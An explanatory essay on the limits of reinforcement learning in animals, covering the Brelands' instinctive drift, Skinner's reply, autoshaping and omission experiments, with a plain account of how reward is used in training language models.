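# Biological limits on reinforcement: instinctive drift, taste aversion and preparedness, and whether neural networks have a counterpart

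## What reward was supposed to be able to teach

Reinforcement is the strengthening of a response by a consequence that follows it, such as food. Psychologists of the early and middle twentieth century built much of their science of learning on it, and most of them assumed that reward could attach almost any response an animal can make to almost any signal it can sense. Findings in the 1960s challenged that assumption. Keller and Marian Breland, two former students of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner who trained animals for amusement parks, reported that well-rewarded tricks gradually gave way to the species' natural behaviours. John Garcia found that a rat made ill after drinking would afterwards avoid the taste of the drink but not a light or noise that had come with it. The psychologist Michael Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, recalls that within about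 a decade of the Brelands' report his field had accepted biological constraints, which are limits that a species' evolved make-up places on what conditioning can produce.

Engineers now use reward to train neural networks, including language models. This raises the question of whether a network's design and earlier training limit what reward can teach it, as an animal's evolutionary history does.

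### Two kinds of conditioning

A dental patient tenses at the sound of the drill, before it touches a tooth. The sound has come before pain often enough to work as a warning, and tensing makes no difference to whether the pain arrives. This is Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, regardless of what the animal does. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov (1927) measured it by counting drops of saliva. In one demonstration, a dog that had learned that a metronome signaled food began to salivate nine seconds after the beats started and produced eleven drops in 45 seconds with no food present. Food placed in the mouth produced saliva within a second or two and required no learning. Pavlov called the inborn reaction an unconditioned reflex and the acquired one a conditioned reflex. Even salivating at the sight of food turned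 out to be acquired. A researcher named Zitovich raised puppies on milk alone, and they did not salivate when he first showed them bread and meat.

A dog that gets a scrap of meat when it whines at the table will whine at dinner tomorrow. This is operant conditioning, also called instrumental conditioning, in which the outcome depends on what the animal does. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike studied it by shutting hungry cats in "puzzle boxes", where they could turn a latch or pull a loop of string to get out and reach food. They got out faster over repeated trials. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) generalised this result as the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to a situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become, "other things being equal", more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the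 connection. He defined a satisfying state by the animal's behaviour, as one it does nothing to avoid and often acts to bring about.

Thorndike also listed the other things that had to be equal: how often and how vigorously the animal made the response, how long the reward was delayed, and the "readiness of the response to be connected with the situation". To illustrate delay, he imagined four boxes whose doors opened one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turned the button. He expected the cat to learn the first box quickest and almost certainly never to learn the last. He found readiness harder to illustrate, but he thought that some responses are easier to connect with a situation than others, even when the animal is equally inclined to make them and pays them equal attention. The founding statement of the law therefore already had a place for biological limits, though learning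 theorists made little use of it over the next half-century.

Skinner replaced the cat's box with one in which a machine delivered the rewards and counted the responses. *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, his 1957 article in American Scientist, describes a hungry pigeon that pecks a lit plastic plate, called the key. The peck brings up a tray of grain for four seconds, and a single delivery raises the rate of pecking. If the experimenter disconnects the tray, the rate falls back, sometimes very slowly. Psychologists call this extinction. After long training in which only every 900th peck produced food, one bird pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours after the food stopped. Such results did not suggest that a response might fade while the food kept coming.

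Reinforcement can only strengthen a response that occurs, so a trainer must use shaping to build one the animal never makes. The trainer first rewards the nearest thing the animal already does, then requires closer versions step by step until the full response appears.

### Any response, any signal

Gregory Kimble, a learning researcher, stated the general view in 1956. "Just about any activity of which the organism is capable can be conditioned," he wrote, and the response could be attached to "any stimulus that the organism can perceive" (quoted in a Macmillan psychology textbook). The assumption that conditioning works about equally well on any response and any signal is called equipotentiality. It was one of the tacit beliefs the Brelands listed in 1961.

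Kimble's sentence is a little weaker than that definition, because it covers what conditioning can do but not how easily. Martin Seligman (1980) stated the stronger version, that all events are equally associable, in *This Week's Citation Classic*, where he looked back on his own attack of ten years before. That attack had proposed a scale from easily learned associations to nearly impossible ones. A response that no amount of reward will establish is evidence against Kimble's claim, though his "just about" allows the odd exception. The stronger version can be refuted by less extreme evidence, such as a fair comparison in which one association takes a single trial and another takes fifty.

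In *Introduction*, an editorial for a journal issue on biological constraints, José Burgos (2015) uses the term "generality assumption" for the broader idea that the laws of learning are the same across stimuli, responses, reinforcers and species. A psychologist can give up the assumption of equal ease and keep this one, because two associations may form at very different speeds and still obey the same law.

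The belief had experimental support. Thirty years before Kimble, Pavlov had written that "any agent in nature" that acts on a suitable sense organ can become a conditioned stimulus. He immediately qualified this, but the limits he named were the fineness of the sense organs and the structure of the cerebral hemispheres. He did not suggest that a signal might work for one consequence and not another. Two of his colleagues had produced sickness with signals that had nothing to do with eating. Podkopaev injected a dog with apomorphine, a drug that causes vomiting, and a minute or two later sounded a note that continued until the nausea began. After several rounds, the note alone brought on a milder form of the drug's symptoms. Krylov injected dogs with morphine daily and found that within a week the preparations for the injection were enough to make them vomit. In the most striking cases, the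 sight of the experimenter was enough.

A reader in 1950 therefore had little reason to think a sound or a sight was a poor signal for nausea. But these results took repeated injections, and neither man compared his signal with a taste. The results show that the association can form, as Kimble claimed, but not whether it forms as easily as others.

Equipotentiality also justified studying whatever animal and task were convenient. Seligman's *On the Generality of the Laws of Learning* (1970) opens with how odd this practice looks without that assumption, since rats in the real world do not come across levers that they must press to eat. As Domjan explains, if the laws of learning are universal, any standard arrangement will reveal them, so a rat at a lever or a pigeon at a key will do as well as anything else. Skinner wrote that he hoped his chosen animal would be representative, but that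 it was first of all convenient. He picked a response that was easy to see and record and that the animal could repeat many times without tiring. Artificial tasks also appealed to researchers of Thorndike's school, who hoped that a task remote from instinct would reveal laws that hold for every creature. According to William Timberlake (2001), in *Integrating niche-related and general process approaches in the study of learning*, Thorndike took care not to reward the clawing and squeezing with which a trapped cat begins.

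Timberlake doubts that the tasks were ever that arbitrary. Pigeons feed by pecking, and they take to the key more readily when it carries a dot about the size of a grain. When he tried to build rat levers from scratch, the rats nosed under them, chewed them, tugged at them and shook them. He argues that the tidy paw-press seen in films came about because experimenters adjusted the lever's shape and position until rats pressed it reliably. Skinner's rat Pliny learned to drop a marble into a hole but kept mouthing the marble and pulling it back out, so Skinner built a chimney around the hole.

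Timberlake admits that experimenters seldom wrote about such tuning, so most of his evidence for it is indirect. But Skinner had partly conceded the point. "The reproducibility from species to species is a product of the method," he wrote in the American Scientist article, because the experimenter chooses stimuli, responses and reinforcers to suit the species. This method works well for studying schedules of reward but poorly for finding responses that reward cannot teach, because an experimenter who runs into one changes the apparatus.

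### Four things a limit can be

"Reward has limits" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

A response may resist acquisition, meaning that the animal never learns to make it reliably, however long the reward is on offer. Thorndike's imaginary cat with the 500-second door fails in this way because of the delay. Before attributing such a failure to the species, an experimenter has to check that the animal ever made the response, since a consequence cannot strengthen a response that never happens.

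In a failure of maintenance, which is stranger, the animal learns the response and collects the reward, but the response later breaks down even though the reward is still available. This differs from extinction, in which the experimenter stops giving the reward. The standard example is the Brelands' pigs, which learned to carry wooden coins to a piggy bank but later began dropping them and pushing them around with their snouts.

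In a failure of association, a learner does not connect a particular cue with a particular consequence, although it readily connects the same cue with a different consequence and the same consequence with a different cue. An experiment has to show that both of these other pairings can be learned. Otherwise, the cue may be too faint to notice, or the consequence too mild to teach anything.

Another possibility is failure of expression, in which the animal has learned something but its behaviour does not show it. Kimble allowed for this in 1961 by defining learning as a lasting change in "behavioral potentiality" (quoted in Burgos). A rat that has just eaten its fill will leave the lever alone, though it has not forgotten what the lever does. A narrow measure can also hide learning. Pavlov recorded saliva and considered movement only when he had a special reason, so he might have recorded a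 dog as untrained if it had learned to turn towards the food tray without salivating.

Failures of acquisition, association and expression can all look the same, because in each case the animal does nothing when the signal comes on. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change the conditions, for instance by making the animal hungrier or pairing the cue with another consequence, and see whether the response appears.

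### How reward enters the training of a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program builds an answer by repeatedly picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again.

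Training changes a network's weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a program runs the network over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. This stage uses no reward, because the text already contains the right answer at every step. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Many settings of the weights would fit the training text about equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the network's inductive bias, its built-in lean towards some solutions over others.

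Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers usually start by training it on examples of good answers, adjusting the weights much as in pretraining. They then train it using preferences or reward. People or another model may compare pairs of answers, and developers can train a second network to predict these judgments and score answers. For some tasks, a program can check the output directly by comparing a sum with the known answer or running code against tests.

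At this stage it helps to think of the model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output. The training program draws several outputs, scores them, and changes the weights so that outputs with above-average scores become more probable and the others less so. Take the simplest case, in which each output *i* has its own adjustable number that raises or lowers its probability *p*ᵢ. The average push on that number is then proportional to

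*p*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

where *r*ᵢ is the score of the output and *r̄* is the average score the policy currently earns. The first factor is the one that matters for limits on reward. An excellent output with a probability of one in a million gets almost no push on average, and in a typical run it gets none, because a thousand draws have only about one chance in a thousand of including it even once.

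Real networks complicate this in two ways. Outputs share weights, so rewarding one output changes the probability of others, including some that the program has never sampled. Many developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model, to keep the two close.

The procedure resembles Thorndike's law, with a number in place of satisfaction, and it shares a difficulty with animal training, which is that reward can only strengthen what the learner already does. Developers sometimes get around this as an animal trainer would, by starting with easier tasks. They can also return to training on written examples, which raises the probability of outputs the model has never produced. The lever box has no equivalent of this method.

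## Instinctive drift: the Brelands' trained animals

Keller Breland joined Skinner's laboratory at the University of Minnesota in the late 1930s. There he met Marian Kruse, a psychology undergraduate, and they married in 1941, according to the University of Central Arkansas' biography *Keller Breland*. During the war they worked on Skinner's project to train pigeons to guide bombs. In 1943 Skinner, Breland and a colleague shaped a pigeon to swipe at a ball. This so impressed Breland that he gave up a promising career in psychology for what Skinner called "the commercial production of behavior" in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11*.

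The Brelands founded Animal Behavior Enterprises in 1947 and opened a tourist attraction, the IQ Zoo, in Hot Springs, Arkansas, in 1955. The University of Central Arkansas' *A Brief History* lists chickens that walked tightropes, rabbits that rode fire trucks and ducks that played the piano. *More Misbehavior of Organisms* (Bihm, Gillaspy and Abbott, 2010) points out that most of the firm's projects took place outside the zoo, for the military, fairs, parks and businesses.

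In their first report to other psychologists, in 1951, the Brelands were entirely optimistic and wrote that the principles of the laboratory worked outside it. Ten years later they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos and whales. Their second report, *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), was a four-page paper in *American Psychologist* about the animal acts that had gone wrong. Its title plays on Skinner's first book, *The Behavior of Organisms*.

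### Five acts that went wrong

The Brelands trained pigs to pick up large wooden coins and put them in a "piggy bank" several feet away. They started with one coin close to the bank, then worked up to four or five coins for each helping of food. Pigs learn quickly and have enormous appetites, and at first a pig would seize a coin, carry it straight to the bank and run back for the next. Over weeks or months, pig after pig slowed down. A pig might still run eagerly to the coin, but on the way back it would repeatedly drop the coin, root it along the ground with its snout, pick it up and toss it in the air. The habit got worse every day, until a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet and no longer got enough to eat in the course of a day.

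The Brelands gave a raccoon a similar task, picking up a coin and dropping it into a five-inch metal box. It easily learned to pick up the coin but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it and getting its food. When the Brelands then required two coins, the raccoon spent seconds, and sometimes minutes, rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing got steadily worse even though it brought no food, and the Brelands abandoned the exhibit.

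Two of the other acts involved chickens and moving objects. In one, a light came on and the chicken pulled a rubber loop, which released a plastic capsule with a toy inside. The capsule rolled down a 16-inch slide and stopped near the end, where one or two sharp pecks would knock it out to the customer and earn the chicken food. Most birds mastered this quickly, but about 20 per cent did not. After sending out a few capsules, these birds began grabbing them, dragging them back into the cage and pounding them on the floor. Some did this with more than half of their capsules. The problem almost always began after the capsules started to roll, rather than while the Brelands were placing them on the slide by hand. The Brelands add that "most chickens" started grabbing at that point, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 20 per cent unless many of the birds later stopped.

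The other act was a baseball game. A chicken in a four-foot cage reached through an opening and pulled a loop attached to a miniature bat. If it pulled hard enough, the bat knocked a small ball up a toy field, and a ball that got past the toy players to the back fence set off a feeder at the far end of the cage, where the chicken ran to eat. The act worked well until the Brelands took the cage away to photograph it. As soon as the ball moved, well-trained birds jumped onto the field and chased it, pecking it in every direction and even knocking it to the floor and following it. They had never been able to reach the ball before, and chasing it had never earned them food, but the Brelands had to put the cage back to stop them.

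The most successful of the five acts came from a failed attempt to train a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds. More than half of the birds developed a vigorous scratching pattern, which became more persistent as the Brelands lengthened the wait, and about another quarter did other things, such as pecking at spots. The Brelands therefore changed the act so that a bantam chicken pulled a loop that started a four-note tune, stepped onto an 18-inch disc and scratched round and round, about twice a second, until food arrived. Visitors thought the chicken was dancing to a jukebox. The bird only had to stand on the disc for 15 seconds to be fed, but it might make over 10,000 scratches in a three-hour working day.

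### The definition

The Brelands called the pattern instinctive drift. They said it occurs where an animal has strong instinctive behaviours "in the area of the conditioned response". As the trainer keeps running the act, the animal gradually replaces the trained behaviour with the instinctive one, although only the trained behaviour is rewarded, and even if the change delays the food or prevents it from coming at all.

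The Brelands recognised each intruding behaviour as something the species does to get food. Chickens scratch the ground before they eat and hammer at seed pods and insects. Pigs root. Raccoons rub and wash their food, which may help take the shell off a crayfish. The Brelands deliberately used the word "instinctive", which most behaviourists disliked. They considered "species-specific" a misnomer, because several species may share an instinct.

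Only the pigs fit every part of this definition. They carried coins well for weeks, and then the carrying gradually broke down even though the rule had not changed. The raccoon had difficulty from its first attempts with the box and never performed the two-coin version properly, so its case is partly a failure of acquisition. The baseball chickens did not drift, since their behaviour changed as soon as the cage was gone. The dancing chicken's scratching did not delay its food, because the chicken was still standing on the disc. In all five cases, a feeding behaviour nobody had trained appeared during a task rewarded with food.

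### Other explanations the Brelands considered

Extinction cannot explain the failures, because the Brelands never stopped giving the animals food for completing the task. Extinction also usually makes an animal do less of the task, but these animals handled the coins and capsules far more than they needed to.

That extra activity is also evidence against fatigue as the explanation, since a tired pig might walk slowly or lie down but probably wouldn't throw a coin in the air and chase it. The Brelands stressed that the intruding behaviours took more physical effort than the trained ones, contrary to the "law of least effort", which holds that an animal will settle on the easier of two routes to the same reward.

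The Brelands first suspected that the pigs were dawdling because they were not hungry enough, so they made them much hungrier. The rooting persisted and grew stronger, which rules out insufficient hunger as the cause fairly well. The Brelands also wrote that greater hunger "merely intensifies this effect", but the evidence for that is weaker. The rooting was already getting worse every day, so it might have kept growing at the same rate had the pigs' hunger stayed the same. To tell whether hunger intensified the rooting, the Brelands would have needed to compare these pigs with drifting pigs whose hunger they left unchanged, and they report none.

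Skinner had found that a hungry pigeon fed every so often, regardless of what it does, tends to develop a ritual, which he called superstitious behaviour. He argued that food strengthens whatever the pigeon happens to be doing when it arrives, so the bird is more likely to be doing the same thing when food next comes. The Brelands conceded that this might account for the dancing chicken, whose food came after 15 seconds whatever else it did on the disc. It is a little surprising that more than half of the birds developed the same ritual by accident, but if hungry chickens mostly scratch, food would often arrive while they were scratching.

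The dancing chicken may belong with the other animals after all, which would make even that concession too generous. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) described activities that appear reliably in situations much like Skinner's, but not close to the delivery of food, so the food cannot be what strengthens them. They suggested that some of the rituals Skinner attributed to accidental reward might have the same causes as these activities.

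Accidental reward does not explain the pigs' rooting. A pig that rooted its way to the bank was eventually fed, but a pig that carried its coins straight there was fed much sooner. Thorndike had already noted that a shorter delay makes a reward more effective, so reward alone should have favoured the direct trip. The Brelands considered this delay the most damaging fact for conditioning theory, because the animals could have eaten at once by doing a small thing they already knew how to do.

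### How strong the evidence is

The Brelands were running a business, and their paper reads more like a field report than an experiment. They chose their five cases "more or less at random" from a great number of failures. They do not give the number of pigs, or the number of chickens behind the figures of 50 and 20 per cent. They had no control groups and published no records of individual animals over time. When an act failed, they dropped or redesigned it, which tells us less about why it failed than a test would have.

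They also drew their cases only from the failures, so the paper cannot show how common drift is, beyond the Brelands' remark that failures were "disconcertingly frequent". Most of their training clearly worked. Four out of five chickens learned to deliver capsules, the baseball chickens performed well inside their cage, and the company made a living from animals that did what it had taught them. Some of the successes may have depended partly on the animals' instincts. The Center for the History of Psychology's *The IQ Zoo* describes the acts as built on the animals' instinctual behaviours, and the dancing chicken shows how a trainer could turn a stubborn habit into the act, leaving fewer failures to report.

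The Brelands also left open whether the drift depended on the long gap between picking up a coin and eating. A pig had to deliver four or five coins for one helping, so most trips to the bank ended with no food. The raccoon's behavior also became much worse when the Brelands went from one coin to two. They could easily have checked by putting a drifting pig back on one coin per meal, but they do not mention trying it.

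The phrase "in the area of" is also vague. The Brelands could say afterward that rooting was close to carrying a coin, but they gave no way to measure closeness beforehand. Without one, a trainer cannot tell which acts will drift, and almost any failure can be blamed on some instinct. The Brelands' list of other problems shows this danger. It includes whales that swallowed the inner tubes they were supposed to handle, hamsters that quit after four or five rewards, cats that would not leave the feeder, rabbits that would not go to it, and a cow that was hard to teach to kick. The whales look rather like the pigs, but the cow seems never to have learned the response, and the hamsters may have been frightened or full.

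The main observation still stands. The Brelands needed only one kind of animal in which a well-rewarded response reliably broke down to refute the belief that such a response lasts as long as the reward does, and they saw this happen in one pig after another. They also had strong commercial reasons to want the pigs to succeed. The paper is much weaker as evidence about causes, which later researchers had to study in the laboratory.

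### Three assumptions

The Brelands blamed the failures on three assumptions that they thought behaviourists made without stating them. These were that an animal comes to the laboratory as "a virtual tabula rasa" (a blank slate), that differences between species are insignificant, and that all responses are "about equally conditionable to all stimuli" (equipotentiality). After 14 years of training animals, they concluded that nobody could adequately understand, predict or control a species' behaviour without knowing its instincts, evolutionary history and place in nature.

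The Brelands' cases count most strongly against the blank slate, since all five animals showed a behaviour that nobody had taught them. The two coin acts show the importance of species most clearly, because the pig rooted and the raccoon rubbed even though they had nearly the same task and the same kind of reward. The cases bear less directly on equipotentiality, since the animals mostly learned their tricks quickly and the trouble lay in keeping them up. The cow that would not kick and the many species that were hard to train to vocalise for food are better evidence against equal ease of learning, but the Brelands describe each only briefly. They also never compared one signal with another, so their paper offers little evidence on the "all stimuli" half of the claim.

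### Skinner's reply

Skinner answered the Brelands in a 1966 essay in *Science*, which appeared again in his book *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (Skinner, 1969). He accepted their observations about the pig and the capsule chickens, but noted that they had not tried any reward other than food as a control. The Brelands' explanation was that the animals treated the coins and capsules as food because they were working for food. To test that, a trainer would have to reward a pig with something else, such as water, and see whether it still rooted. Skinner wrote that nobody could be sure without such a test, but he found the conclusion "plausible" and "not disturbing".

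Instinctive drift did not disturb Skinner because he thought learned behaviour could also intrude on evolved behaviour. One of the pigeons in his wartime project had learned to peck very rapidly at a target for grain. It began to peck at the grain just as fast, too fast to get any into its mouth, and started to starve. The learned habit had overpowered feeding, one of a pigeon's strongest evolved behaviours. Skinner concluded that the facts did not show evolved behaviour to be generally stronger than learned behaviour.

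The pigeon is a single anecdote, of the same quality as the Brelands' own, and pigeons also eat by pecking, so the bird had not exactly abandoned instinct for an arbitrary trick. But it is a good objection to the Brelands' shortest statement of their principle, "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior", which sounds like a law without exceptions. Their longer definition is easier to defend because it covers only cases where a strong instinct is close to the trained response.

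Skinner responded more sharply to the claim that behaviourists held the three assumptions. He called it a myth and wrote that "no reputable student of animal behavior" had ever held them. He had a point about what behaviourists had published, since even Kimble had stopped short of claiming equal ease. But the Brelands had called the assumptions tacit, and a tacit assumption shows up in what researchers do. Skinner fitted his experiments to the species, which shows he knew that species differ. This practice also meant that he would seldom encounter behaviour like that of a pig that prefers rooting to eating.

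David Palmer, in a 2012 foreword to Skinner's book, recalls that Skinner's critics "crowed with delight" over the Brelands' findings while Skinner took them calmly. Marian Breland Bailey, who had married the animal trainer Robert Bailey after Keller's death in 1965 and continued the work with him, remembered Skinner's first reaction differently. In a 2001 interview published by CattleDog Publishing, she said that biologists, anthropologists and psychologists interested in species differences had welcomed the paper, but that many behaviour analysts, as Skinner's followers call themselves, had read it as a defection. She said Skinner "took it that way himself at first", but that they later made up with him.

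Marian Breland thought the 1961 paper had been misread. "It didn't mean that we were abandoning operant conditioning," she said, only that people had to look at other animals and see what they did. She conceded that Keller was outspoken and had probably said things that some people took the wrong way. The paper gives some support to both readings. The Brelands wrote that they did not mean to disparage conditioning techniques, but they also called their examples "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory". They added that recent work by ethologists, who study animals' natural behaviour, had done more for their practical control of animals than recent reports from American learning laboratories. These statements are compatible if a technique can be sound while the theory behind it is incomplete. Her career fits that view. The firm trained over 15,000 animals in 47 years, according to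 CattleDog Publishing, and the Encyclopedia of Arkansas lists her among the first psychologists to use reward in teaching people with intellectual disabilities to look after themselves.

Bailey and Bailey (1993), in *Misbehavior*, maintained that many behaviour analysts had once failed to recognise the importance of species differences, which contradicts Skinner's claim that this charge was a myth. They thought the vast majority now accepted instinctive behaviour, though perhaps under another name. For example, *How Is Physiology Relevant to Behavior Analysis?*, published in a behaviour analysis journal, argues that behaviour analysts can safely ignore biological processes, but that ignoring the products of those processes, including instinctive drift, might be a serious mistake.

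Calling rooting an instinct explains where the behaviour came from, but not why a pig that had carried coins properly for weeks would start rooting at them. Staddon and Simmelhag thought drift looked more like Pavlov's kind of learning than Thorndike's.

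## Why a rewarded response gives way to an unrewarded one

Pigs are born with a tendency to root but not with an interest in wooden coins. Burgos (2015), in *Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model*, concludes that the intruding behaviour must involve some learning, and asks what kind and how it interferes with the response that earns food.

The leading explanation combines operant and Pavlovian conditioning. The trainer sets up an operant task, in which carrying the coin earns food. But a coin is also present each time before the pig eats, so the pig forms a Pavlovian association between coins and food. Animals tend to approach an object that predicts food and use their feeding movements on it, which for a pig means rooting. A pig cannot root at a coin and carry it at the same time, so rooting interferes with carrying. Later experimenters call this kind of intruding behaviour "misbehaviour".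 A pig that stops to root usually still gets its coins to the bank eventually and eats, so the coin continues to predict food.

A trainer cannot easily remove Pavlovian learning from operant training. In *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, Lewon and Domjan (2026) point out that every operant procedure involves a situation, a response and an outcome. Whenever the response produces a reward, the situation has also come before that reward, so the animal can learn that the situation predicts it. Experimenters can demonstrate Pavlovian learning without operant learning, but Lewon and Domjan doubt that anyone can demonstrate operant learning without Pavlovian learning.

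### Autoshaping

Brown and Jenkins (1968) tested whether pigeons would start pecking a key without the usual shaping. They lit the key for a few seconds and then gave the bird grain, whether or not it had pecked. Lewon and Domjan report that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the lit key at least once within 160 trials, and most of them started between the 20th and the 40th. According to Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, this procedure, called autoshaping, produces steady pecking sooner than feeding the birds only when they peck.

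Skinner's accidental reward could explain why a bird keeps pecking, since grain arrives soon after each peck, but not why it first pecks, since no peck has yet been followed by food. Brown and Jenkins therefore focused on when first pecks occurred. They compared birds that saw the light before the food with birds that got the food first and birds that got light and food at unrelated times. Only the birds that saw the light before the food reliably began to peck.

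Rats do something similar with levers. Peterson and colleagues slid a lit lever into the cage for 15 seconds and then delivered food, and the rats came to lick and gnaw the lever. They made much less contact with a second lever that never preceded food. When the reward was pleasurable brain stimulation, the rats mostly sniffed and pawed at the lever. This comparison is close to the control that Skinner said the Brelands had left out. Changing the reward but not the lever changed how the rats handled it, as the Brelands' explanation requires.

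### When pecking cancels the food

The law of effect could still explain the pigs' rooting as a response that food rewarded after a delay. An omission schedule rules out that explanation, because making the response cancels the reward. Sheffield (1965) devised the schedule for dogs, which lost their food on any trial in which they salivated at the signal. One dog, Vicki, kept salivating at the signal over 800 trials.

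Williams and Williams (1969) applied the same rule to pigeons. A key lit up for six seconds and grain followed, unless the bird pecked the key. All ten birds trained under this rule from the beginning started pecking, and nine kept pecking. Other birds had first earned food by pecking, and when the rule changed, their pecking declined slightly but continued for more than 1,000 trials.

The pigeons did notice that pecking lost them food. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) describes a further experiment in which Williams and Williams lit a second key at the same time as the first. Pecking the second key had no effect on the food, and the birds came to prefer it. When the experimenters swapped the two keys without warning, the birds soon switched too. The consequences of pecking therefore affected where the pigeons pecked much more than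 whether they pecked.

The birds pecked a third key, which stayed lit all the time, when it was the only one available, but not when another key lit up just before food. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that an object loses its attraction if it is also present between trials, when no food is coming. They use the same idea to explain why the birds pecked at the light instead of waiting at the food tray. It might also explain why the Brelands' pigs rooted at the coins and not the bank, since the bank was presumably always present.

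In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave each pigeon two kinds of trial and matched how often food came on each. Pecking a red key cancelled the food, while pecking a white key had no effect on it. The birds were sensitive to the rule that pecking the red key cancelled food, but they still pecked it.

One reason may be that a pigeon's key peck can be either of two responses. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (Schwartz and Williams, 1972), the first pecks a bird made were brief, whatever the training procedure. Selective reward changed how often the pigeons made long pecks but not short ones. Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks belong to normal feeding and that food increases them directly, while long pecks depend on their consequences. If so, reward fails to control only the short pecks, but a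 switch behind the key records both kinds as the same response.

Researchers disagree about how persistent the pecking is. Sanabria and colleagues ran a slightly different version, in which the light stayed on for a fixed time even if the bird pecked. Their pigeons largely stopped pecking, and the few remaining pecks did not differ significantly from what remains after ordinary extinction. Rats' responding may weaken too. In *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance of flexible and inflexible cue-directed motivation* (2023), an experiment that also tested a drug, rats pressed a food-predicting lever less over successive sessions once pressing cancelled the food.

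Lesaint and colleagues attribute the conflict between the pigeon experiments to differences between individual birds. Some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the signal for food, and others, called goal-trackers, go to where the food will appear. In their model, one system plans ahead and a second attaches value to objects such as the key light. The model reproduces the birds that persisted when the second system has a weight of 0.9, and the birds that stopped when it has a weight of 0.2. Their explanation is possible, and one bird in the original experiment did behave like a goal-tracker, earning more than 90 per cent of its food. But Lesaint and colleagues set the weights by hand and aimed only to match the general pattern. Their explanation also requires one laboratory to have had nearly all sign-trackers and the other nearly all goal-trackers. Differences in breeding or housing might have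 produced that split, but the difference in procedure is at least as good an explanation for the conflicting results.

Food itself can attract an animal in the same way as a signal for food. Hershberger (1986) put chicks in a "looking-glass" environment, where they had to run away from visible food to get it, and they failed to learn to do so. Dayan and colleagues compare the chicks with dogs that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler released behind a boomerang-shaped fence with food on the other side. A dog released far enough away ran around the fence and ate. A dog released close to the food ran straight at it and failed to reach it. The dogs could evidently solve the problem, but they didn't use that ability when they were close to the food.

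### Rats with ball bearings

The pigeon experiments use a light on a wall, which a bird cannot pick up or carry off. Two groups adapted the Brelands' coin task for the laboratory, using rats instead of pigs and ball bearings instead of coins. Burgos reviews both groups' experiments.

Boakes and colleagues (1978) trained rats to drop steel or nylon balls into a hole for food or water. As the Brelands would have expected, the rats chewed the balls and did other things that earned nothing, and they took longer to deliver the balls. Boakes and colleagues concluded that the feel and sight of the ball had become a Pavlovian signal for the reward, and that the behaviour this signal evoked interfered with delivery.

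In one experiment, Timberlake, Wahl and King (1982) presented rats with a ball before food, without requiring them to do anything with it. Within about five trials, the rats began to treat the ball much as they treat food. In two other experiments, the rats had to touch the ball to get food. They gnawed, pawed, nosed and carried it, which tended to delay their food. Since the rats behaved comparably when the ball merely came before food, the requirement to touch it cannot have been necessary for the misbehaviour.

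This is better evidence about causes than anything the Brelands had, because the experimenters could remove the operant task and see what behaviour remained. Misbehaviour appeared where a ball predicted food, as the explanation requires. But the rats started chewing within five trials, which makes them a poor match for the Brelands' pigs, which carried coins properly for weeks before they began to misbehave.

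### What a signal for food evokes

Skinner described Pavlovian conditioning as "a process of stimulus substitution", in which a signal comes to produce the response that another stimulus originally produced. A pigeon would then treat a light that predicts grain as it treats grain. The same rule would explain why pigeons peck the key, rats gnaw the lever and pigs root the coin, and it makes definite predictions.

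Some of those predictions fail. If a ball simply stood in for the reward, rats working for food and rats working for water should treat it very differently. Boakes and colleagues found that rats working for water delivered the balls only moderately faster, a smaller difference than the researchers thought substitution predicted. The rats also took longer with nylon balls than with steel ones, although both predicted the same reward. Nylon balls may be nicer to chew, which would mean that the ball's own properties matter as well as what it predicts.

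Cleland and Davey, whose work Lewon and Domjan describe, varied the signal more drastically. Rats approached a light that came before food, but when the signal was a clicking sound, they explored the food cup instead. Both signals predicted the same food, so the food alone cannot have determined what the rats did. Lewon and Domjan consider stimulus substitution an outdated account of Pavlovian conditioning in general.

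Timberlake's alternative, the behaviour-systems account, starts from how a species is organised to feed. A rat's feeding system includes ways of searching, handling and eating, each suited to certain objects or events. A signal for food engages the parts of the system that suit the signal. A rat tends to handle and gnaw a signal that is a small object it can hold, but a click gives it nothing to handle, so it searches for food instead. Timberlake (2001) traces this approach to Niko Tinbergen's work on digger wasps. Tinbergen moved the landmarks around a wasp's freshly dug nest and showed that the wasp had memorised their positions as it left to hunt, which it needed to do to bring food back to its young.

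The behaviour-systems account explains the nylon balls and the clicker better than substitution does. But like the Brelands' phrase "in the area of", it is hard to refute unless an experimenter can say beforehand which behaviour a signal will engage. Timberlake, Wahl and King did make one such prediction. They wrote that misbehaviour can interfere with the required response, be independent of it or be compatible with it, and predicted that the compatible kind would help. The Brelands' dancing chicken roughly fits this prediction, since scratching at the disc kept the bird standing on it.

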